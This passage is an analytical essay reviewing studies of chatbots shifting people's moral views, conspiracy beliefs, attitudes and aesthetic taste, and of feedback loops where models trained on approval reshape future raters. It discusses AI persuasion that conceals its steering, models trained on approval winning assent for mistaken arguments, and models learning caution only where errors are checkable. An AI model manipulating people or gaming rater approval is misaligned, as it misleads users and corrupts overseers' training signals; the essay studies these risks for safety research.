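| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised scores for the outlook it argued for and did not significantly change scores for the other. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological outlook and 0.98 in utilitarian outlook. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

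Nobody in this experiment judged the dilemmas three times without a chatbot, so we can't tell what effect repetition alone would have had. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is still good evidence that the chatbots influenced people. That difference persisted, which Lyu and colleagues take as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. However, the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their earlier verdicts.

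A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested whether the influence carried over to other questions. Some participants judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The deontological chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations compared with this control group and lowered utilitarian scores by 0.75. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67.

Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not been instructed to discuss. The researchers estimated that the stronger deontological outlook reduced agreement with ten of the policies by 0.22 to 0.52 points on a 7-point scale, and reduced willingness to vote for all 11. The policies included abortion rights and gun restrictions, but also the death penalty and the torture of terrorists, so people had not simply moved left or right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry more about doing wrong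 prefer to leave existing policies alone. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect, perhaps because people who focus on consequences still disagree about what those will be.

The estimates assume that the change in outlook caused the change in policy views. But the researchers randomly assigned chatbots, not outlooks, so something else about the conversations may have contributed. Even so, a rater who has only discussed abstract dilemmas with a system might later score its answers about government surveillance differently, and a developer who searched the transcripts of those discussions for political persuasion might find none.

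### Stricter or more lenient in five minutes

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated eight kinds of misconduct, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the same act again. In four of the rounds the chatbot tried to change their judgment, and in the other four it chatted about harmless topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the acts a third time.

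The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if below 5. Among the 26 people who had ratings below 5, those ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 right after the conversation and were at 4.67 two weeks later. The higher ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. In the control rounds, the average hardly changed at first, from 5.58 to 5.55, and was 5.38 at the end.

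The chatbot almost always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway. Someone who gives an act a 9 may be in a harsh mood, and might give it an 8 on another day without hearing any argument. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The control group's average can hide it, because high ratings that fall and low ratings that rise cancel out.

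In their supplement, Teng and colleagues therefore split the control ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings that the chatbot had argued about moved in both directions, so regression to the mean does not explain the immediate effect.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. By the follow-up, control ratings that began above 5 had also fallen significantly, although nobody had argued for leniency. The researchers showed that the persuaded ratings held steady between the second and third measurements, but did not report how their total change since the first compared with that of the control ratings. If persuaded ratings fell by 0.5 points at once and then held steady, while control ratings held steady and then fell by 0.5, the total change after two weeks would be the same in both groups.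 This possibility also casts doubt on their claim that the effect grew stronger with time.

A chat about pets is also a weak comparison, because any five-minute discussion of the misconduct, even a balanced one, might have softened extreme judgments.

Participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that chatted about pets. The researchers infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but do not report asking them. The chatbot's instructions described it as neutral and told it never to reveal which way it was steering. Under most accounts of manipulation discussed earlier, that concealment would count against the chatbot, but a developer could not have detected it from the likeability ratings alone.

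### What movement in both directions shows

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people to judge two trolley problems, in which sacrificing one person saves five, and then showed them ChatGPT's arguments against their judgments. Afterward, 32 percent reversed their judgment about diverting a trolley and 37 percent about pushing a man off a footbridge. Some would have changed their minds anyway, as people did in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, but the trolley study can't show how many because no group judged again without seeing an argument. People who had found a judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it.

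In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, random assignment decided which moral theory a person leaned towards two weeks later. A participant might give sincere and intelligent reasons for the new view, but would probably have given reasons for a conflicting one after talking to the other chatbot. How much a person's conviction counts as evidence depends on how often good and bad arguments convince people:

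odds that the argument is right, once it convinces = odds beforehand × P(convinced if right) / P(convinced if wrong).

If right and wrong arguments each convince 35 percent of people, the fraction equals 1 and being convinced is no evidence at all.

Nobody can measure those two percentages for disputed moral questions, but researchers can estimate something similar where there are facts to check. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the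 two shifts was not significant. Participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84, so training on those ratings would have favoured the misleading side.

Truth did have some advantage. Arguments against the conspiracies moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for them moved 7 percent that far. If people were equally likely to hear either side, about 70 percent of shifts that large would be towards disbelief.

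The advantage grew when Costello and colleagues told an ordinary version of the model to use only accurate claims. Arguments for conspiracies then raised belief in them by 4.6 points, while arguments against them still lowered it by 11.0. Developers could impose the same rule on moral arguments, which often depend on facts such as how much a pig suffers or how many patients an experiment helps. But fact-checking can't determine how much the pig's suffering should count against the patients' recovery, so once both sides have the facts right, the rule may do little to favour the better moral argument.

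People may have learned something even though their views moved in both directions. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, each chatbot strengthened one outlook without significantly weakening the other, so each group may have started to notice something it had neglected. That explanation fits the second experiment less well, because people who talked to the deontological chatbot ended up less utilitarian than the control group. The participants in Hong Kong may likewise have realized that their first ratings were hasty, but they would need a reason to think so besides the fact that a chatbot had persuaded them.

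### Progress by whose standard?

A moral realist thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If experiments on pigs are wrong, the system that raised approval from 40 to 70 percent has brought its raters closer to the truth. If the experiments are acceptable, the system has won approval for a mistake, which is gaming when the truth is the intended standard. A realist could add that people who reach a true view through a bad argument still lack moral understanding.

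Realists have to explain how anyone could find such truths. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog answers that people already know many things they cannot verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. People also acquired some philosophical knowledge even though evolution selected them for reproduction, not philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog therefore thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that people could, in principle, build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions.

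An idealizing subjectivist instead asks what people would value on reflection, so the raters have made progress if they would still endorse their new opinion of the experiments after reflecting well. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, thinks there may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practices to such experiments, but that people can still care about extending them in their own way. Teaching an AI system to do this would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. But if the order of the arguments affects what people conclude on reflection, this standard may not settle whether the raters should have changed their minds.

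A proceduralist counts a change of mind as progress, whatever the conclusion, if it came from a fair discussion in which people heard accurate claims, could raise objections and faced no pressure. A realist would object that a fair discussion can end in a terrible conclusion. The proceduralist can reply that the realist has no better way of finding the right conclusion.

A realist would say that the two chatbots built by Lyu and colleagues cannot both be right where their verdicts conflict. A subjectivist would ask whether each person would keep the new outlook after reflecting on the other chatbot's case. A proceduralist would distrust the change in both groups, because each person heard a chatbot committed to one side.

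### Can anyone recognize progress from the outside?

Developers can't consult moral facts or complete anyone's reflection, so they need signs of progress that they can check.

One possible test is whether a new view survives the best case against it. In the conspiracy study, people who had heard false arguments were told about the deception and given corrections in a second conversation. Their belief in the conspiracy fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. That is encouraging when the correction is true, but in a moral debate the same result might only show that people side with whoever speaks last. Testers could check this by randomly varying which side goes last. If people reach the same view either way, the speaking order does not explain it.

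But the opposing case may also be persuasive and wrong, especially if another AI system writes it. One researcher suggests a more cautious approach: the assistant warns a user, before they open a persuasive letter, that a different letter could have convinced them of the opposite. The warning gives the user a reason for caution without exposing them to more persuasion, and they can then decide whether to read the letter they received.

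Another possible sign is convergence, where people who start with different views end up closer together. The Hong Kong experiment shows how easily a designer can produce this. The researchers programmed the chatbot to push both strict and lenient judgments towards the middle. Among the 26 people with ratings on both sides of the midpoint, the gap between their stricter and more lenient judgments shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3 after two weeks, though regression to the mean may have contributed.

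Bentham's Bulldog recommends looking for convergence among AI models instead. Suppose five models each have a 70 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no moral question. If their errors are independent and all five agree, they have about a 99 percent chance of being right. If they always agree because they learned from the same texts, the chance is still 70 percent. A subjectivist wouldn't expect everyone to converge, since people with different values might reflect well and still disagree.

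Durability is a poor sign of moral progress. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, about 72 percent of the shift towards deontology and 81 percent of the shift towards utilitarianism remained after two weeks. These theories compete, so durability can't show which is better. Good changes can also fade, as the new policy opinions from the America in One Room deliberation mostly did. Durability mainly helps to rule out people who agreed just to be polite.

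A more informative test may be whether an argument works equally well whoever profits from it. Suppose 50 percent of people accept an argument for experiments on pigs when it comes from an animal charity's assistant, but only 20 percent accept the same words from a drug company's assistant. Much of the argument's force then comes from trust in the speaker. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may be open to moral arguments from chatbots because they think chatbots have no agenda. Training on approval gives a system something close to an agenda, and developers could tell half the raters this to see whether the argument still works. However, this test can miss fallacies that fool people whoever presents them.

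A stronger version of this test changes who benefits and lets the system choose its own arguments. Developers would train one copy of the system to turn raters against the experiments and another to make raters accept them, with the same rule about accuracy. If each copy converted 50 percent of its raters, its success would reflect its training rather than the merits of the case. If one converted 60 percent and the other 20 percent, the more successful copy could have the better argument, or it could be helped by a bias that most people share, such as a preference for conclusions that let them go on living as they do.

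### Persuasive but mistaken philosophy

An AI system can lead people into moral error even if it has no incentive to change them. The computer engineer Wei Dai has long warned that even AI systems aligned with their users might unintentionally corrupt human values. He draws a comparison with image classifiers, which can work well on ordinary pictures but fail on unfamiliar ones, or on pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses.

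He describes several ways a well-meaning system might expose them. It could give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer pleasures that some part of a person finds irresistible. While trying to learn what people like most, it could in effect search for whatever makes their judgment fail. And when someone sincerely asked for help with a moral question, it could give an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

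A critic asked how people's values could fail in this way if those values are the standard. Dai replied that people's values probably make sense only in a limited range of situations, and that outside that range their responses may be close to random. Treating those responses as what people really want would then be a mistake. Someone who thinks approval makes things good could accept this reply by counting only approval given in situations people are equipped to judge.

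Others answer that people can reason explicitly, and so can notice when an intuition has led them into unfamiliar territory. Dai agrees that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but points out that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. He also thinks that deliberate manipulation has an advantage over defence, because a manipulator can easily check whether the target has accepted the new values, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. People who are sure of their values can tell an AI system to block every message that might change them, but people who still want to learn would lose the chance to do so if they did the same.

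In July 2026 another critic of AI development described how ordinary training could produce persuasive but mistaken philosophy. Suppose a developer trains a model in moral philosophy by having professional philosophers rate its arguments. Training then rewards the arguments they find convincing, whether or not those arguments are correct. The critic considered penalizing the model whenever it wins approval for a provably wrong answer, in the hope that it would also become less persuasive when mistaken on other questions. The critic doubted that this would work, partly because the model might learn to be careful only on questions where someone can prove it wrong.

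Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and proposes that philosophers grade the quality of a model's reasoning whether or not they agree with its conclusion. People can often recognize better philosophy than they could write, so the graders could train a model somewhat more competent than themselves. That model would grade the next one, and so on. Rewarding good arguments for unwelcome conclusions would at least reduce the incentive to flatter the graders' existing opinions.

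But graders can mistake persuasiveness for competence, just as participants in the conspiracy study rated the misleading arguments as stronger. Philosophers should do better than most people, although the order in which they see cases affects their judgments too. Errors could also build up as models grade one another. If each round had an independent 95 percent chance of preserving good judgment, the chance of preserving it through ten rounds would be about 60 percent. A speaker on a Forethought podcast doubted that such repeated self-evaluation works well enough. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal follower of Kant might be as competent as the ideal utilitarian, in which case grading competence would not distinguish between them.

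Carl Shulman has a proposal that relies less on judges' impressions, and Bentham's Bulldog finds it more promising. Developers would train several advanced systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would find out which approach does best in areas with checkable answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the systems that use it about morality. A system could not do well on these tests just by sounding convincing. However, Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that a good forecaster with bad moral starting points might reason flawlessly to bad conclusions. An idealizing subjectivist would add that good forecasts do not show which extension of a person's values that person would accept.

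Developers could ask people directly, but Carlsmith warns that a highly capable system may know that people's answer depends on how it explains the question, so it would in effect choose the answer by choosing the explanation. He still thinks that people can survive many philosophical mistakes, and that the gravest danger is a mistake that permanently sets them on the wrong path. That is a reason to keep moral changes open to challenge. In the example of the pigs, developers could keep one system trained on the converts' ratings and another trained on newcomers' ratings, so that a capable system can still argue against whichever view is mistaken.

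## What happens when AI systems shape the tastes of future raters?

People who read AI-written poems every day may gradually change their idea of what a good poem sounds like. Some of them, or their children, will later rate a newer model's poems. Training then fits that model to tastes that earlier models helped form, and its poems may in turn shape the tastes of the next raters.

An AI system can change what future raters like just by giving current raters what they like best, even if nobody targets a particular reader.

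Slight preferences among raters can have a large effect on outputs. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue medical abstracts. The version tuned on human feedback used the adjective "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the untuned version. Yet when people chose between an abstract with many of the words the tuned version overused and one with few, they picked the one with many only 52.4 percent of the time. The two versions also differed in other training, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Juzek and Ward recruited people from the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and note that raters and users may expect different vocabulary.

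### Stable is not the same as good

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of models that change what they predict. Write D(θ) for the data that appear once a model with settings θ is in use. Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining, which fits new settings to the data that the old ones produced. If the settings stop changing, they have reached a performatively stable point θ_S, where

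θ_S = the θ that minimizes average error on D(θ_S).

A performatively optimal model instead minimizes average error on D(θ), the data that it would itself produce.

A simplified version of their coin example shows the difference. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 75 percent is stable, because it makes the chance exactly 75 percent. A forecast of 83 percent is too high, since it raises the chance to only 77 percent. But it has a slightly lower average squared error (0.183 compared with 0.188) because it makes the coin easier to predict.

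Neither kind of point has to be good for people. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that expects an applicant to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose the applicant has a 30 percent chance of defaulting at the high rate and a 10 percent chance at a low one. The bank's records will match its prediction whether it predicts 30 percent and charges the high rate or predicts 10 percent and charges the low one. Both predictions are stable, but the applicant is better off with the low rate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a constructed example in which retraining settles on the worst available model by the developers' own measure.

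### A toy model of drifting taste

The following model is invented, and its numbers are not estimates. Let taste be how ornate a poem has to be to seem natural to readers, starting at 0. Raters slightly favour excess, so they give their highest ratings to poems 5 units more ornate than that. Each new model learns to write such poems, and 80 percent of raters approve of them. Readers then get used to what they read, and their taste moves 20 percent of the way towards the new poems:

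next taste = taste + 0.2 × 5 = taste + 1.

Taste drifts by 1 unit a round without ever settling. In a second version, older books and teachers also pull taste back towards its starting point by 5 percent of the distance each round:

next taste = taste + 1 − 0.05 × taste.

The drift stops when the pull equals 1, which happens at a taste of 20.

| Round | Taste without the pull | Poems without the pull | Taste with the pull | Poems with the pull | Approval in both versions |
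|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 80% |
| 30 | 30 | 35 | 15.7 | 20.7 | 80% |
| 60 | 60 | 65 | 19.1 | 24.1 | 80% |

Approval stays constant because the poems are always 5 units ahead of the people rating them. A developer who looked only at each round's ratings could not tell whether taste had moved by 60 units, by 20 or not at all. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the similar point that the data a stable predictor produces cannot refute the claim that it is the best predictor.

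The drift doesn't raise the score, so it isn't gaming by the earlier causal test, and removing the incentive to influence raters wouldn't prevent it. But by the original readers' taste, the poems have become much worse. If approval falls by 1 point for every unit between a poem's level and the raters' favourite, those readers would give the round 30 poems only 50 percent approval in the version without the pull.

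As with Bob and Diana, the numbers don't show whether the change is bad. If the scale measured subtlety, the same numbers could mean that people were learning to enjoy harder poems.

The strength of the pull determines where taste settles. A 10 percent pull would stop the drift at 10 units, and a 1 percent pull would stop it at 100. The pull could also weaken over time, because readers who grew up with the ornate poems have no plainer taste to return to and may find the older books dull.

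Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed a more general version of the cycle. In each round, users pick their favourites from a model's outputs, developers train the next model on those picks, and users' preferences move towards the new model's average output. Wei and colleagues proved that if developers train only on the picks, any distinctive kind of output with a large enough head start takes over, and users' preferences settle on it. If developers mix in enough reference data from outside the cycle, the system reaches the same stable state from any starting point.

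They also ran the cycle with an image generator and a simulated user. When the user initially wanted aeroplanes, their share of the images rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds, and cats came to dominate when the user initially wanted cats. But when 90 percent of the training images came from a fixed, balanced collection, the mix stayed nearly even in both cases. The simulated user wanted a single kind of image from the start, so that kind would probably have come to dominate even if preferences had never moved. The experiment is therefore better evidence of changes in outputs than of changes in taste.

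### Changed outputs

Much of the evidence on homogenization concerns what people produce with AI, not what they like. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. A writer who accepts a model's plot may still prefer to read other plots. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) attributes the similarity partly to the experiment's design, which in effect gave every writer the same AI collaborator.

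The same paper cites a result that comes closer to showing a change in people. Participants who had received strategic coaching from an AI system had less diverse ideas as a group than participants who had never had AI help, even after the coaching stopped.

Studies of whole websites are harder to interpret. Researchers often convert each text into a list of numbers called an embedding and measure how similar the embeddings are on average. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after ChatGPT's release while liberals' comments changed far less. When they replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, the difference between the groups was still 81 percent as large. The measure had mostly picked up changes in comment length. Better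 measures showed that the two political camps had grown more alike between 2019 and 2022 and had stopped doing so before ChatGPT appeared.

Controlled experiments give fairly good evidence that AI help can make people's work more alike, but little evidence about taste. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) similarly found that rewriting research abstracts with a language model weakened traces of the writers' native languages, but it left open whether familiarity with AI text also changes how people write on their own.

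### Changed speech

Spontaneous speech is better evidence of a change in people, because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's words. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tracked words that ChatGPT favours. The enlarged version of their study covers 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts up to April 2026. They estimated how often speakers would have used each word without ChatGPT by combining the usage trends of words that it neither favours nor avoids. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 percent above this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

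They also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used particular words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. When asked to choose between the two words, they preferred the chatbot's 63 percent of the time. Only 3 percent of participants had noticed the pattern in its word choices.

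This is strong evidence that exposure changes the words people use. The choice between two words also suggests some change in preference, but preferring "mug" a few minutes after a game is very different from a lasting change in literary taste.

But use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts later fell to 15 percent below the estimate, after the public came to see it as a sign of AI writing and newer models began to use it less. Other words ChatGPT uses often, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common. The toy model doesn't include such a backlash, which could stop or reverse a drift.

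People can resist a style only if they recognize it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen (2026) analysed a public test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human and named a favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent of favourites were AI-generated, and many of these people thought a human had made the picture they chose. The test measured tastes only once, so it can't show whether AI pictures have changed them.

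### Changed attitudes and standards

Several experiments have found that biased writing assistants change what people think as well as what they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both its users' posts and their answers to a later survey.

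*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments with 2,582 people, on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a 5-point scale, including those who accepted none of its suggestions. About three-quarters of those given the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and a disclaimer about AI mistakes did little to prevent the shift. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests one reason is that people writing with AI spend less time producing their own ideas and more time evaluating and extending the assistant's.

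Random assignment makes this good evidence of a short-term change in attitudes. But the researchers had biased the assistants on purpose, and the attitudes were opinions about policy rather than tastes.

Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, come closer to measuring a change in standards. They asked image generators for pictures of ordinary people, such as doctors and shop workers, without mentioning looks. Human raters found the faces from all 23 generators compared more attractive than photographs of real people, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points on a 7-point scale. Alvero and colleagues find this unsurprising because developers tune the generators towards images that users like. The gap resembles the 5 units of excess in the toy model.

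They then had 570 people evaluate job applicants. Some saw the profiles of 12 real candidates mixed with several profiles that had AI-generated faces, chosen for their attractiveness. Others saw ordinary photographs in place of the AI faces. The real candidates' photographs and qualifications were the same for both groups, but people who saw the AI faces would have interviewed 72.5 percent of the real candidates, compared with 77.4 percent for the other group. People who saw the AI faces also rated the real candidates less trustworthy. Lightly retouched photographs had no such effect.

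The candidates did not change, so the difference must come from the people judging them. But it may be a brief contrast effect, since the study lasted one session. The AI faces also differed from the photographs in polish and other ways, so attractiveness may not be the cause.

### Evidence for the whole cycle

None of these experiments followed people until they rated a later model. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a laboratory study of only one round of this cycle, using a perceptual task. People judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI system that had learned a bias from earlier participants. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the system disagreed, and their own bias grew.

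Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for the full cycle in real use. They first modelled a group of N − 1 people and one AI system estimating an unknown quantity. The system learns from the people, who treat its answer as independent evidence and so count their own opinions twice. If λ₁ is how much weight the system gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is how much weight each person gives to the system's, the group becomes confident in a false answer when

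(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The theorem is about questions with a true answer. Questions about poems may not have one, but people could still mistake an echo of their own past ratings for independent support.

Qiu and colleagues then examined 837,989 conversations between users and ChatGPT models. They reasoned that if the cycle is real, the ideas in users' messages should become less diverse when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On their main measure, which covers ideas about morality, politics and religion, this happened at all three replacements they could study. But over the whole period, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

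They call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Users may have brought different tasks to the new models. The topics people ask a chatbot about are also only loosely related to what they like, so the drops are weak evidence that tastes are changing.

### Novels, radio and schools

People have always acquired their tastes from their surroundings. Novelists taught readers to enjoy new kinds of story, radio turned some songs into standards, and schools decide which poems children learn. Alvero and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers and employers shaped ideas of beauty long before image generators existed. A developer who tried to keep tastes from changing would only preserve the results of earlier influences.

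That is a good reply to anyone who thinks drift is bad in itself, but a less convincing reason to expect AI to have the same effects as older media.

Neither scale nor a common source clearly sets AI apart from broadcasting. More than a billion people have adopted language models, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), but broadcasters also reached enormous audiences. Yakura and colleagues compare chatbots to early broadcast media, in which a few sources reached many people. Competition between AI companies may add little variety, because *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that people's writing converges even when they use models from different companies. A few dominant companies could also steer taste deliberately. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms with enough of this "performative power" can move populations towards more profitable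 outcomes.

Speed may matter more. ChatGPT had over 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a developer can change the style of every user's assistant in a single update. A literary fashion that takes decades to spread gives critics and rival writers time to respond. Critics can also read the same novel as everyone else, but a chatbot writes something different for each user, so no critic sees what most readers see. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) warns that people may keep engaging with cultural content without noticing that it has got worse.

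The most important difference is probably that AI systems are optimized on people's responses. Radio stations followed audience figures and publishers follow sales, but a novelist can write a book that the public dislikes, and schools don't choose poems by pupils' ratings. Writers and teachers with their own standards provide some of the pull in the toy model, while a system trained only on approval provides none. Such a system can also adjust to small preferences that a publisher would never detect. Developers could restore some of the pull by also training on other standards or on reference data from outside the cycle, though Yakura and colleagues caution that human language may no longer be an independent source of such data.

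### Measuring drift

The most direct way to measure drift in taste is to compare people exposed to AI outputs with similar people who are not. However, few people now avoid AI text entirely, and those who do may have had different tastes to begin with. A developer could instead keep some randomly chosen users on a model with a fixed style for two years while everyone else received the updates. This would still understate the drift, because users on the fixed model would read what the others post. For example, if taste moved 10 units among users with the updates and 4 units among the rest, partly because of those posts, the difference of 6 would be too low.

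Developers could also keep dated collections of poems and have a new panel rate them every year without seeing the dates. In the toy model without the pull, the poems of round 0 got 80 percent approval at the time but would get only 50 percent from raters in round 30. The collections should include poems by people and cover the whole range from plain to ornate, so that the ratings show whether the panel's favourite level has moved from 5 to 35 or the panel has just grown tired of the old model's poems.

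Such panels need to be large. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) suggests that an AI system may predict a person's aesthetic ratings better than that person's own later ratings do. So a change in one reader's ratings could be ordinary fluctuation, but a shift in the average of several thousand readers would be harder to explain that way. Recruiting both returning and new members would help distinguish people whose taste has changed from newcomers who grew up with different poems.

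Average approval can also hide a loss of variety. As *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out about essays, quality scores can rise while the work becomes more uniform. Developers could measure variety in taste by asking people to choose their favourite from ten styles of poem and calculating

effective number of styles = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₀²),

where each p is the share of people who choose that style. If every style gets 10 percent, the result is 10. If one gets 60 percent and the other nine share the rest equally, it is about 2.6. The panel should see the same poems each year, all of similar length, so that a fall in the number reflects a change in the readers and not in the poems.
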